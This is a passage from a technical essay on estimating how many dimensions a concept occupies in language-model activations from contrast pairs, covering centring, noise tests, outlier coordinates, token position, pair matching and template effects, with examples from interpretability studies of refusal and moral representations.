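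The count is the same with or without the concept, so it can't be used to detect that the concept is missing. The other measures rise when they should fall. Without the concept, the participation ratio goes from 3.18 to 3.86 and the entropy rank from 4.41 to 4.86. If the concept's strength varies a little, a contribution of 9 might consist of 8 from the average strength and 1 from its variance. Centring would remove the 8 and leave the concept no stronger than one topic direction.

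This error has occurred in working software. The blogger bamdad, in *Two bugs in repeng*, describes what happened with a library for extracting steering vectors when the positive prompt was always "Tell me about oceans." and the negative prompt ran through a list of baseline words. Since the positive activation $h^+$ never changes,

$$\delta_i - \bar\delta = (h^+ - h_i^-) - (h^+ - \bar h^-) = -(h_i^- - \bar h^-)$$

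When the positive prompt is constant, centring the differences leaves exactly the variation among the negative prompts. At every layer, the library's direction had an absolute cosine of 1.000 with the first principal component of the negative prompts alone. The library's directions from two halves of the data agreed at only about 0.1 to 0.4, whereas the difference of means agreed at about 0.98. The report limits the fault to sets with a constant positive prompt, because some variation in the concept can survive centring when the positive prompts also vary.

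*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compares centred PCA with an uncentred SVD of the same difference matrix as ways to find directions that control a model's refusal of harmful requests. Both methods worked in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, but for Llama 3.1 8B the paper lists SVD and not PCA among the effective methods. Centring removes the average difference, which would explain the Llama result. In the Qwen model, either the strength of refusal varied enough for PCA to recover the refusal direction, or another direction was just as effective.

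A dimension count from contrast pairs should therefore use the uncentred matrix, or a centred one with the mean direction added back. Both options also retain any nuisance difference that is constant across pairs.

### Tests against random noise

Since the weak tail does so much damage to a fixed threshold, the natural remedy is to estimate how large the values would be if the data were only noise, and to count the directions that exceed this level. For a matrix of independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each entry, random matrix theory gives the level directly. The largest value approaches the Marchenko-Pastur edge,

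$$\lambda_+ = \sigma^2\Big(1+\sqrt{d/N}\Big)^2$$

With noise of 0.01, 4,096 coordinates and 500 pairs, the edge is about 0.15. It is far above 0.01 because, with fewer pairs than coordinates, chance alignments concentrate the noise in the directions the sample spans. All seven directions in the example exceed the edge and the noise does not, so the count is 7. This is much better than 375 and correct as a count of the non-random directions, but still seven times too high for the concept.

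Parallel analysis estimates the noise level from data. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes Horn's original version, which simulates uncorrelated columns with the same variances as the real ones. The first direction counts if its value exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of the largest simulated values. The second direction's value must then exceed the same percentile of the second-largest simulated values, and so on until a direction fails. A later version, which Dobriban analyses, instead shuffles the real entries within each column separately. This keeps each column's values but breaks up any pattern that links the columns.

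Dobriban proves that, under certain conditions, the permutation method selects the directions that rise clearly above the noise. For the same reason, it cannot solve the problem of unmatched prompts. Prompt length shifts thousands of coordinates in a consistent pattern, just as the concept does, and shuffling the columns breaks up both patterns. A nuisance direction passes the test because it is real structure, and the null hypothesis is that the data have none. Rejecting that hypothesis does not show whether the structure belongs to the concept, which is what the researcher wants to know.

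More data makes this worse, because a more powerful test finds more of the ways in which the prompts differ. In the simplest theory, a direction stands out from the noise only if its contribution exceeds $\sigma^2\sqrt{d/N}$. With the numbers above, this threshold is about 0.029, so a minor difference in punctuation that contributes 0.02 is missed. With 2,000 pairs, the threshold falls to about 0.014, so the punctuation difference is detected and the count goes up by one.

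The tests can also mistake noise for signal. Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, made a matrix with one true direction and noise whose variance differed between regions. Permutation-based parallel analysis found eleven directions, because shuffling a column spreads its noisy entries evenly over the rows. Difference vectors probably have uneven noise too, since a pair of long, loosely matched texts will differ in more ways than a pair of short ones.

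Very strong directions have the opposite effect. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) describes "shadowing", in which a large signal prevents parallel analysis from detecting smaller ones, and finds that existing versions of the method remain sensitive to it. In the example, a length direction with variance 40, spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, adds almost 0.01 to the variance of each. After the shuffle, this added variance looks like noise and roughly doubles the estimated noise level. A strong nuisance direction can therefore hide weak nuisance directions or a weak second direction of the concept itself.

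Column shuffling has a further problem with contrast pairs. Permuting a column doesn't change its average, so if the concept has constant strength, every shuffled matrix still contains all of it. On the uncentred matrix, the largest value is about 9.1 both before and after shuffling, so the procedure can stop at the first comparison and report zero dimensions. On the centred matrix, it finds the six nuisance directions.

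Random signs seem to offer a way out, because the concept's average disappears when half the difference vectors point the other way. But flipping the sign of whole difference vectors has no effect on the uncentred spectrum. Let $S$ be a diagonal matrix with $+1$ or $-1$ for each pair. The flipped difference matrix is $SD$, and

$$(SD)^\top(SD) = D^\top S^\top S D = D^\top D$$

since $S^\top S$ is the identity. Every singular value stays exactly the same in every random trial, so the comparison always produces a tie. It would be easy to mistake this for a valid null. Swapping the positive and negative labels at random is a reasonable way to test whether the *average* difference is larger than chance, because the average does change. It says nothing about rank.

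Hong and colleagues flip the sign of each matrix entry independently at random. This scrambles patterns across coordinates, including that of a constant concept, but preserves the size of each entry and therefore any unevenness in the noise. In the noisy example with 500 pairs, the method would find all seven directions. The guarantee against false discoveries requires the noise entries to be independent and symmetric. The coordinates of an activation are far from independent, so variation that a researcher regards as noise may still have enough pattern to be counted as a dimension.

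### A moral subspace with 385 dimensions

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applies the 90 per cent rule to real contrast pairs. The paper studies how language models represent morality, using texts with and without moral content from three datasets: Moral Stories (explicit actions), Understanding Fables (short narratives with a moral) and ETHICS (everyday judgements). The activations come from layer 16 of OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion parameters. Each activation has 4,096 coordinates and is averaged over the content tokens of a text.

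The paper illustrates the contrast with schematic pairs. In one, a driver called Dan stops to help a fallen cyclist, while in the neutral version he slows behind the cyclist and waits for a traffic light. The two sentences share an opening, a person and a setting, but the neutral one replaces the accident and rescue with a traffic light. The next pair, about change from a shop, has its own differences in content.

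Pooling the difference vectors from all three datasets gave singular values of 31, 18, 15 and 14, followed by a long flat stretch with no elbow. The squares of those four values alone would give a count of 4 under the 90 per cent rule and a participation ratio of 2.6. With the flat stretch included, the uncentred 90 per cent rule gave 385 dimensions, about a tenth of those available. The worked example produces a similar count from 500 pairs with seven real directions and faint noise, so a count this large doesn't require a complicated concept.

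Reblitz-Richardson then projected the refusal direction, a direction for the speaker's persona and random directions onto the 385-dimensional subspace. All projected at 0.7 to 0.8, where 1 would mean that a direction lies entirely inside the subspace. If these figures are shares of length, like the paper's other projections, about half to two thirds of each direction's squared length fell within a subspace that was supposed to represent morality. A direction drawn evenly from all 4,096 dimensions would project at only about 0.31, which suggests that the random directions followed the model's usual pattern of variation, as they do in the paper's standard comparison.

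The paper concludes that the threshold measures "content rank, not moral rank", and that the resulting subspace "discriminates nothing". The projections support this well. A subspace specific to morality should capture moral directions more fully than unrelated ones, but this one captured a large part of the unrelated directions. The projections don't show how many of the 385 directions are moral, only that the count doesn't measure this. Reblitz-Richardson instead built a three-dimensional subspace from the average difference in each dataset, and used a causal experiment to test what refusal relies on.

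The rules can give very different counts for the same dataset. Moral Stories alone had one dominant direction with 7.5 per cent of the variance of the differences, above a flat tail, and Reblitz-Richardson calls this source rank one. By the 90 per cent rule, it must have at least twelve dimensions, because no later direction can have a larger share than the first. That largest share also means the participation ratio must lie between 13 and 178. Counting only one direction assumes that the other 92.5 per cent is story content, which is plausible for stories about unrelated events but doesn't follow from the spectrum. The leading direction may also contain constant nuisance differences.

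### Outlier coordinates

Some models have a few coordinates with very high variance, which can push the count down instead of up. The companion paper *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that one coordinate accounts for 59 per cent of the activation variance in Qwen2.5 7B and one coordinate for 32 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. The largest share in OLMo-3 was 1.4 per cent. The usual remedy is to standardise, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation so that all have equal variance.

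| Model | Participation ratio, raw | Participation ratio, standardised |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 43 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 89 |

On raw activations, the Qwen model seems to have a single dimension. One coordinate has 59 per cent of the variance, but if it were uncorrelated with the rest, the participation ratio would be at least 1.9. Other large coordinates therefore probably rise and fall with it. The length direction of 40 in the worked example had the same effect, lowering every count because it dominated the variation.

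These measurements are of activations, not of differences within contrast pairs. An outlier coordinate can still dominate the differences if its value depends on punctuation or on where a text begins. Parallel analysis does not prevent this, because Dobriban's proof requires each direction to involve more than a few coordinates. Shuffling the outlier's column leaves its variance unchanged, so the shuffled matrices have an equally large eigenvalue and the test can stop before it counts any dimensions.

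Standardisation doesn't recover a true count either. It more than doubled the participation ratio of OLMo-3, which has no comparable outlier. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the outliers but also magnifies thousands of low-variance coordinates, which lengthens the tail. Reblitz-Richardson also tried removing every coordinate with more than 5 per cent of the variance. The two methods gave opposite results in one test of whether refusal lies in the moral subspace. After standardisation, refusal projected at 0.20 and the controls at 0.10. After removal, refusal projected at 0.21 and the controls at 0.45 to 0.55. Counts from different models are comparable only if the researcher treats the coordinates the same way, and even then the treatment may suit one model better than another.

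### Token position

The count also depends on where in the text the researcher records the activation. The companion paper compared three choices, using the same 240 texts per model and the same layer. The first was the chat template's control token just before the model's reply, the second was the last content token, and the third was an average over all content tokens.

| Model | Control token before the reply | Last content token | Average over content |
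|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 14.7 | 62.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6 | 42.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 97.3 | 26.7 |

The participation ratio is four to nine times as high at the last content token as at the control token. Llama's 97.3 is also far above its raw value of 1.5 in the outlier analysis, so how much an outlier coordinate affects the result depends on which tokens and texts are sampled.

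To check that the low values didn't just reflect the number of texts, Reblitz-Richardson shuffled the values within each column and computed the participation ratio the same coordinates would have without correlations. The control-token values were 4 to 8 per cent of this reference, so the activations at that token vary along few directions, whatever the texts are about.

Many contrast-pair studies record activations at the last token of the prompt, which in a chat model is often such a control token. A low count there may reflect the token's position more than the concept. Recording at the content tokens is likely to give a higher count, but it also picks up more of the pairs' differences in wording and topic. In OLMo-3, related directions were indistinguishable from unrelated ones at the control token. Projections of moral directions from one dataset onto the span of those from the other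 two were 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557).

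## What pair matching removes and what it leaves

The worked example has seven directions because the two texts in each pair differ in length and in five topic features as well as in the concept. Pair matching is meant to prevent this by writing both texts with the same length, topic, template and wording, except where the concept requires a change. How much this lowers the number of directions depends on how closely the two texts vary together across pairs.

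### The covariance of a difference

Let $a_i = h(x_i^+) - \bar h^+$ be the deviation of one positive activation from the average positive activation, and let $b_i = h(x_i^-) - \bar h^-$ be the same for the negative side. The difference vector then deviates from its own mean by $a_i - b_i$. Multiplying this by its transpose gives

$$(a_i - b_i)(a_i - b_i)^\top = a_i a_i^\top + b_i b_i^\top - a_i b_i^\top - b_i a_i^\top$$

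and averaging over the pairs gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\delta) = \mathrm{Cov}(h^+) + \mathrm{Cov}(h^-) - \mathrm{Cov}(h^+,h^-) - \mathrm{Cov}(h^-,h^+)$$

*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* uses this identity to warn against inferring the covariance of paired differences from the positive texts alone. The uncentred spectrum is the spectrum of that covariance matrix plus $\bar\delta\bar\delta^\top$.

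The pairing affects only the cross-covariances, because $\mathrm{Cov}(h^+)$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(h^-)$ are each computed within one set of prompts. If the partners are arbitrary, the topic of a positive text carries no information about the topic of its partner. The cross-covariances are then zero apart from chance, and the differences contain the full topic spread of both sets. The average of the cross-covariances over all possible pairings is exactly zero, because each $a_i$ is paired with every $b_j$ equally often and the $b_j$ sum to zero. In a single random pairing, the correlation between a feature of the positive texts and a feature of the negative texts has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, which is about 0.045 for 500 pairs and 0.14 for 50.

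For a single feature with standard deviations $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ and correlation $r$ between partners, the identity becomes

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2 - 2r\sigma_+\sigma_- = (\sigma_+-\sigma_-)^2 + 2(1-r)\sigma_+\sigma_-$$

Suppose each topic feature in the worked example has a variance of 0.5 on each side. With arbitrary partners, the differences have a variance of 1, the value in the original spectrum. If partners correlate at 0.9, the variance falls to $0.5 + 0.5 - 0.9 = 0.1$. Prompt length has a variance of 2 on each side, so at the same correlation the variance of its difference falls from 4 to 0.4. The concept's contribution of 9 comes from the mean difference, so pairing doesn't affect it.

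| Pairs | Spectrum | 90% rule | Participation ratio | Entropy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | 9, 4, five at 1 | 6 | 3.18 | 4.41 |
| Length matched | 9, 0.4, five at 1 | 5 | 2.41 | 3.74 |
| Topics matched | 9, 4, five at 0.1 | 2 | 1.88 | 2.25 |
| Both matched | 9, 0.4, five at 0.1 | 1 | 1.21 | 1.57 |

Matching topics alone reduces the number of dimensions counted at the 90 per cent threshold from 6 to 2. Matching length alone reduces it only to 5, although length is the strongest single nuisance direction. Fully matched pairs give a count of 1 only if the correlation in every nuisance feature is at least 0.89, and at 0.85 the count is 2 again. With a 95 per cent threshold, the same fully matched pairs would give a count of 3.

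A high correlation doesn't remove all the topic variance when the concept changes how strongly the model responds to the topic. Suppose the topics match perfectly, but the response to one topic feature is 1.5 times as large when the concept is present. The variance is then 0.5 on the negative side and 1.125 on the positive side. Even with $r = 1$, the differences have a variance of 0.125, more than the 0.1 left after imperfect matching. Closer matching can't remove this variance because it comes from an interaction between the concept and the topic.

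Matching can even strengthen a nuisance direction. In the multiple-choice pairs on corrigibility, both members contain the same question, which cancels in the difference, but one ends in A and the other in B. The letters therefore have a correlation of $-1$, and the letter contributes a variance of $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 + 2\sigma^2 = 4\sigma^2$ to the differences. With random partners from other questions, half the pairs would end in the same letter, and the letter would contribute half as much variance, $2\sigma^2$.

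### Why a good mean says nothing about the rank

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, use a difference of means for both sentiment, where the sentences are unpaired, and truthfulness, where correct and incorrect answers share the same questions. The same formula works for both datasets because it doesn't depend on which texts are paired.

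Tests of the mean direction therefore cannot detect bad pairing. The mean may steer the model well and agree closely between two halves of the data even if the partners are random and the estimated rank is six times too high. Ong and colleagues offer a way to check their steering vectors by extracting each pair's difference vector again and comparing the average with the stored direction. This would catch a wrong layer or a corrupted file, but not scrambled pairs, because scrambling leaves the average unchanged.

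Writing matched prompts also reduces the sampling error of the mean difference. Across repeated samples of pairs, the covariance of the mean is $\mathrm{Cov}(\delta)/N$. With 50 pairs, the error along one topic direction has a standard deviation of about 0.14 for unmatched prompts and 0.045 for matched ones. This gain comes from having the same topics on both sides, so shuffling the prompts later does not remove it.

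The invariance also requires each negative to appear exactly once. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) pair activations after the model has run. They match each positive token's activation with the closest negative activation in the same batch, measured by cosine distance, and several positives may share one negative. The average difference across these pairs need not equal the ordinary difference of means, because it weights each negative by the number of times it was matched.

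Choosing partners by activation creates another problem for counting dimensions. The nearest negative resembles the positive in every respect that affects the activation, including the concept. A safe answer that the model represents as slightly unsafe is more likely to be paired with an unsafe one, so the concept makes up a smaller share of the difference between them. Hiramatsu and colleagues want to isolate a contextual difference instead, and the method may achieve that for token identity, which strongly affects the distance. Matching on the prompts avoids the problem because the researcher can ignore the concept when judging whether two texts are alike.

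### The shuffled-pair check

Since re-pairing changes only the cross-covariances, a researcher can use it to measure what the matching achieved. The check needs no new model runs:

1. Compute the uncentred spectrum of the difference matrix with the true partners.
2. Keep all the activations, but permute the negative side so that each positive activation gets a partner from another pair.
3. Subtract again and compute the new spectrum. The difference of means has to come out the same as before, and if it doesn't, there is an error in the code.
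4. Repeat this with many permutations to see how much the shuffled spectrum varies by chance.
5. Compare the two spectra in their original units. The gap is what matching cancelled.

On average, the sum of the shuffled spectrum exceeds the sum of the matched one by twice the trace of $\mathrm{Cov}(h^+,h^-)$. In the worked example, the shuffled values sum to 18 and the matched values to 9.9. Matching removes the other 8.1, which is the part of the length and topic variation that partners shared.

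Setting the cross-covariances to zero in the formula, instead of running the permutations, gives the right total variance but the wrong dimension count. The resulting matrix can have rank $2N-1$, whereas a difference matrix with $N$ rows has rank at most $N$, and most counting rules are sensitive to this difference.

Comparing the spectra matters more than comparing the counts, because matching can raise a count. In the version of the example where length contributes 40, matching length alone at a correlation of 0.9 lowers that contribution to 4 and raises the 90 per cent count from 2 to 6.

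Shuffling the pairs could also test whether the paired differences in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* spread widely because large shared directions cancel. If the two sides vary in similar ways, shuffled differences have about the same normalised spectrum as one side alone, and any extra spread in the true differences would come from cancellation. If the shuffled differences spread just as widely as the true ones, the two sides must vary along different directions. The study did not vary the pairing, so its results fit either explanation.

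Researchers already use shuffled partners for other purposes. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compares a sentence's neighbours in activation space with those of its paraphrase or of a sentence with the same syntax. Shuffling the partners reduces the similarity to about zero, which shows that it came from how the sentences were paired and not from general properties of the two sets. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) studies how models recognise paraphrases, and its control replaces the second sentence of a pair with another from the same language and the same portion of the data.

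Keeping the language fixed while shuffling partners is a useful refinement because the same approach can show which kind of matching matters. In the worked example, shuffling partners only within a topic preserves the topic match but breaks the length match, which raises the count from 1 to 2. Shuffling only among prompts of similar length breaks the topic match and raises the count to 5. With real prompts, the effects of topic and length would overlap because some topics need longer texts.

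A random permutation leaves one pair intact on average. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026), which concerns embeddings of images and their captions, avoids this with a Sattolo cycle, a procedure that links all the items in one random loop so that none keeps its partner. This makes little difference with hundreds of pairs but is worth doing with twenty. The paper also varies the fraction of items it re-pairs, using 0, 10, 25, 50 and 100 per cent. Applied to the fully matched example, these fractions would give 90 per cent counts of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Re-pairing a quarter of the items would therefore quadruple the apparent rank. Even a few careless pairs in an otherwise well-matched set can considerably inflate the estimate this rule gives.

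The check measures how much nuisance variation matching removed, but not how much remains. The gap might be large because the pairs share their topics, even though differences in wording still add twenty directions to both spectra. The check also can't detect a nuisance difference that is constant across pairs, because that difference is part of the mean. For a feature like the answer letter, the shuffled value is lower than the matched one, so the gap along that direction has the opposite sign.

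### Pairing designs in use

In their study of how many directions control refusal, Wang and colleagues contrasted 200 harmful requests with a separate list of harmless ones. The pairing between the lists is arbitrary, so the cross-covariances should be near zero, and the variation in topic within both lists enters the difference matrix in full. The order of the lists doesn't affect the average difference, but it partly determines the second, third and fifth directions that Wang and colleagues take from PCA or SVD.

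Reblitz-Richardson's request twins come closer to matched pairs. In one illustrative pair, the first request asks for help to "embezzle funds from my employer without getting caught", and the second for help to "handle my employer's funds honestly and keep clean records". Both begin with the same five words, have nearly the same length, and concern an employer's money. They still differ in more than harm, since the harmful request mentions getting caught and the harmless one mentions records instead. Another pair contrasts synthesizing a toxin at home with storing cleaning chemicals safely, which changes the task as well as the intent. Reblitz-Richardson accurately calls the twins surface-matched. Contrasting them removes most of the difference in surface form but leaves some of the difference in subject.

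The same paper includes five requests of increasing severity, with the surface form kept as similar as possible. They start with a monthly budget and move through bank fees, cash deposits and hidden income to laundering money from an illegal sale. All five are about money, but each step also changes the transaction. Graded sets like this can show whether the difference grows along one line as harm increases, provided that the changes in transaction don't produce directions of their own.

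Ong and colleagues match more strictly, using the same prompt in a shared template for both members of a pair, with the behaviour expressed in one and suppressed in the other. Topic and template cancel except where they interact with the behaviour. Differences remain in the words that express or suppress the behaviour and in the expected length of the reply. They report that the first uncentred component of such pairs almost coincides with the mean difference, as the identity predicts when $\bar\delta\bar\delta^\top$ outweighs the spread along every other direction. This is a good sign for a steering vector, but it doesn't limit the number of weaker directions. A mean contribution of 9 would dominate whether there were five topic directions or fifty.

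A fourth design matches the question and has a model write the answers. For refusal in general contexts, Wang and colleagues had one model generate 200 harmless queries, prompted the model under study for five refusing and five compliant answers to each, and kept 200 pairs that a judge approved. The two texts in a pair share a query but differ in the length and wording of the answer. Refusals are usually short whatever the query, while a compliant answer may be one sentence or several paragraphs, and the instructions for generating the queries called for a range of expected answer lengths. The length gap therefore varies from pair to pair and adds at least one direction.

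The topic doesn't cancel completely either. A compliant answer about nuclear fusion is full of physics, while a refusal may mention fusion once. The topic feature then has a larger standard deviation on the compliant side, so the term $(\sigma_+-\sigma_-)^2$ stays above zero even though both texts begin with the same query. The persona pairs in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, which combine five pairs of opposing instructions with twenty questions, have the same weakness because the activations are averages over whole generated responses.

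Of these designs, the shared template is best for counting directions in a behaviour that a prompt can request, and request twins are best for properties of the request itself. Generated answers show the behaviour instead of a request for it, but a researcher would at least need to select answers of similar length. Neither of Wang and colleagues' sets is well suited to counting directions. The two sets also contrast different things, harmful requests in one and refusing answers in the other, so matching alone can't explain why their steering results differed so much.

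### The cost of near-identical pairs

Stricter matching leaves fewer pairs. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) compares texts in which a relation between two people runs in opposite directions. It accepts a pair only if the total number of tokens and the number in each answer option match exactly. This leaves 30 valid pairs for Pythia 2.8B and 20 for Qwen2.5 7B. The sets differ because the two models tokenize text differently, so a pair that matches for one may not match for the other, even if its texts have the same number of words or characters.

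A difference matrix from 20 pairs spans at most 20 dimensions. Comparing it with one from 30 pairs would mix differences between the models with differences in the number and content of the pairs. The researcher could use only pairs valid for both models, but that would leave 20 at most. For most concepts, allowing gaps of a token or two and keeping several hundred pairs is probably better.

Very small edits can also shrink the part of the activation difference that comes from the concept. Changing "cannot" to "can't" in a long email alters its formality only slightly. The two texts give identical activations up to the first changed token, because the model reads from left to right, and at the last token the edit is one influence among many. The rest of the difference may not shrink in proportion, because the new word has its own associations and computers round activations to limited precision.

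Suppose matching has removed all the length and topic differences, leaving only the concept and noise with a variance of 0.0001 in each of 4,096 coordinates. The noise variance adds up to 0.41. If the concept still contributes a variance of 9, it accounts for 96 per cent of the total, so the 90 per cent rule gives 1 and the participation ratio is 1.09. If the edits are so slight that the concept has a tenth of its former strength, it contributes 0.09, or 18 per cent of the total. The 90 per cent count then rises to about 3,600 in the population spectrum, though the count from a sample can't exceed its number of pairs. The participation ratio rises to 31.

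The model's representation of the concept is the same in both cases, and the error comes from rules that divide by the total variance. A test against the noise level would still find one direction with 500 pairs, since 0.09 is far above the random-matrix edge of about 0.0015. Anyone who tightens the matching should therefore report the length of the mean difference vector and the total variance along with the dimension count. If the mean shrinks faster than the total, the edits have become too small for a normalised rule.

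For some concepts, the required change is something a researcher would want to match. Verbose and concise answers can't have the same length, formal and informal English differ in vocabulary, and an English text and its French translation share few tokens. Negation usually adds a word, but an added "not" is the same difference in every pair. Formality changes different words in different pairs, so replacing "kids" with "children" in one pair and "buy" with "purchase" in the next can add a direction for each replacement. Pair matching can't remove these differences without also removing the concept.

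### The missing experiment

There may be no published experiment that keeps a set of contrast prompts fixed, changes only their partners, and reports both spectra. The algebra guarantees that re-pairing changes only the cross-covariances. It doesn't show how large they are in real models, and the correlation of 0.9 in the worked example is an assumption.

A suitable test would use several hundred matched pairs on about ten topics and record activations at a content token and at the last token. It would compute the spectrum with the true partners, with partners shuffled within topics, with partners shuffled across the whole set, and with only some of the pairs shuffled. All versions would have the same prompts, number of pairs and mean, so only the pairing could change the result. Shuffling can only loosen a match, so the test should also include new negative prompts written to match the positives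 more or less closely.

The new prompts would have to use the same kind of negative example as the original ones. An enthusiastic review can be contrasted with a hostile or a neutral one, and Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* that this choice changes how much the directions beyond the mean difference contribute. Switching from hostile to neutral reviews while tightening the match would mix the effect of the new negatives with the effect of closer matching.

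If unmatched topics and lengths inflate the count, the gap between the spectra should lie mainly along directions that separate topics or follow length. As the match tightens, the number of directions above the noise should fall and then level off, because interactions and required changes of wording remain. If the true and shuffled spectra hardly differ, the variances of topic and length on each side would help explain why. Large variances would mean that the pairs failed to match what the model represents, and small ones would mean that topic and length never caused the high count.

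## What template diversity does to the count

Matching prompts cannot remove every difference between templates. To study formality, a researcher might ask the same question twice, once after an instruction to answer formally and once after an instruction to answer casually. The two instructions will differ in more than formality, so researchers usually write several pairs of instructions and combine each pair with every question. This improves the estimate of the concept's direction but makes the estimate of how many directions the concept has less accurate.

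### Better mean, higher rank

In this section, a template is one such pair of instructions. Suppose template $t$ adds its own vector $\alpha_t$ to every difference vector built with it, on top of the concept difference $su$. With one template, the mean difference is $su + \alpha_1$. With $T$ templates, it is $su + \bar\alpha$, where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the template vectors. If these vectors are independent, average to zero in the long run and have an expected squared length of $\sigma^2$, then

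$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\bar\alpha\rVert^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

Four templates therefore halve the typical length of the unwanted part, and a hundred reduce it to a tenth.

The part of $\alpha_t$ that averages out of the mean remains in the difference matrix, because each row still contains its own $\alpha_t$. The deviations $\alpha_t - \bar\alpha$ have an expected squared length of $\sigma^2(1 - 1/T)$, which grows with $T$ as the contamination of the mean shrinks. These deviations sum to zero, so they span at most $T-1$ directions, as the differences among topics do.

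The $1/T$ rule holds only if the templates have independent faults. If every positive instruction is longer than its negative counterpart, the effect of length stays in the mean no matter how many templates are averaged. Instructions that one language model wrote in a single batch, or that a researcher made by rewording one original, probably share many faults.

A small example shows both effects. Suppose seven templates for one behaviour each give a mean difference vector, scaled to unit length, and any two of these vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.4. Stack them as the rows of a matrix $V$. The products between rows form

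$$VV^\top = 0.6\,I + 0.4\,J$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is a seven-by-seven matrix of ones. $J$ has one eigenvalue of 7 and six of 0, so $VV^\top$ has one eigenvalue of $0.6 + 2.8 = 3.4$ and six of 0.6. These are the squared singular values of $V$, and they add up to 7. The 90 per cent rule needs 6.3. The first five values add up to 5.8 and the first six to 6.4, so the rule assigns six dimensions to one behaviour.

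The simplest explanation of such vectors is that they all share one direction, which accounts for 40 per cent of each vector's squared length, and that each template has a separate direction, which accounts for the other 60 per cent. If so, adding more templates of the same kind has the following effect.

| Templates | Angle between the mean and the shared direction | 90% count | Participation ratio |
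|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51° | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 25° | 6 | 3.57 |
| 70 | 8° | 59 | 5.81 |

The estimated direction improves from poor to good while the 90 per cent count rises from 1 to 59. The participation ratio levels off at 6.25, still far above one. Centring makes the seven-template case worse because it removes the value of 3.4 and leaves six equal values, for a participation ratio of exactly 6.

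### Separating templates from questions

When a researcher combines every template with every question, the design itself shows where the extra directions come from. Let $\delta_{tq}$ be the difference vector for template $t$ and question $q$. It splits into four parts:

$$\delta_{tq} = m + a_t + b_q + r_{tq}$$

The vector $m$ is the average of all the difference vectors. The template effect $a_t$ is the average for template $t$ minus $m$, the question effect $b_q$ is the average for question $q$ minus $m$, and $r_{tq}$ is the remainder. With $T$ templates and $Q$ questions, the average of $\delta_{tq}\delta_{tq}^\top$ splits in the same way:

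$$mm^\top + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_t a_t^\top + \frac{1}{Q}\sum_q b_q b_q^\top + \frac{1}{TQ}\sum_{t,q} r_{tq}r_{tq}^\top$$

The cross terms vanish because the $a_t$ sum to zero, the $b_q$ sum to zero, and the remainders sum to zero within every template and every question. Each part therefore has its own spectrum, and we can apply any of the counting rules to it.

| Part | Maximum number of directions | With 5 templates and 100 questions |
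|---|---|---|
| Shared effect $m$ | 1 | 1 |
| Template effects $a_t$ | $T-1$ | 4 |
| Question effects $b_q$ | $Q-1$ | 99 |
| Interaction $r_{tq}$ | $(T-1)(Q-1)$ | 396 |

The maxima add up to 500, the number of rows. The actual ranks need not add up to the rank of the whole matrix, since two parts can share a direction. For example, if some templates and some questions both lead to longer replies, length may appear in both $a_t$ and $b_q$.

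The shared effect contains the concept and every nuisance difference that is constant across the whole set. The template effects contain differences in wording and any change in the concept caused by an instruction. The question effects $b_q$ contain the interaction that topic matching doesn't remove, which is the change in the concept's difference vector from question to question. If the activations come from the replies, $b_q$ also contains differences in content between the two replies. The last part combines template-question interactions with noise, and the two can't be separated with only one difference vector per combination of template and question.

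Averages over few templates are also unreliable. With five templates, each question average retains a fifth of the remainder's variance, so the estimated question effects are nonzero even if there are no real ones. A researcher can check for this by estimating every $b_q$ separately in two groups of templates. The two estimates should point the same way if the question effect is real, but not if they come only from the remainder. Subtracting each $a_t$ from its rows is a simple form of nuisance regression, with the template labels as regressors.

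### Seven prompt types in one model

Real templates can differ much more than those in the example. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven prompt types on 36 multiple-choice datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. They used the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and recorded activations at layer 13. The seven types are all the combinations of one or more of three components: an answer already filled in, an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and five worked examples that do the same. For each dataset and type, they computed a difference of means from 250 training samples and tested it as a steering vector on 500 others.

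Cosine similarities between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. At 0.07, two vectors for the same behaviour are almost at right angles. Sampling error can't explain such low similarity, because vectors of the same type had similarities above 0.99 when the team drew new sets of 200 to 500 samples. Each prompt type has a stable direction, so more questions would not make the directions more similar.

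All the types of vector steered about equally well on average, raising the score of the target answer relative to the alternative. But with every type, steering moved many samples the wrong way, about a third overall and between 3 and 50 per cent depending on the dataset.

These results show large template effects. They don't show how many dimensions the seven vectors span, because that depends on all 21 similarities, not just their range. The types are also not independent templates. If the three components simply added their effects, all seven vectors would be sums of the same three vectors, so they would span at most three dimensions.

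Part of the disagreement comes from token position. Braun and colleagues recorded the activation at the answer when the prompt had one filled in, and otherwise at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to choose an answer. They give this as a likely reason for the low similarity between filled and unfilled types. It can't be the whole explanation, because similarities were also low within each group, as low as 0.25 among the filled types and between 0.32 and 0.44 among the unfilled ones.

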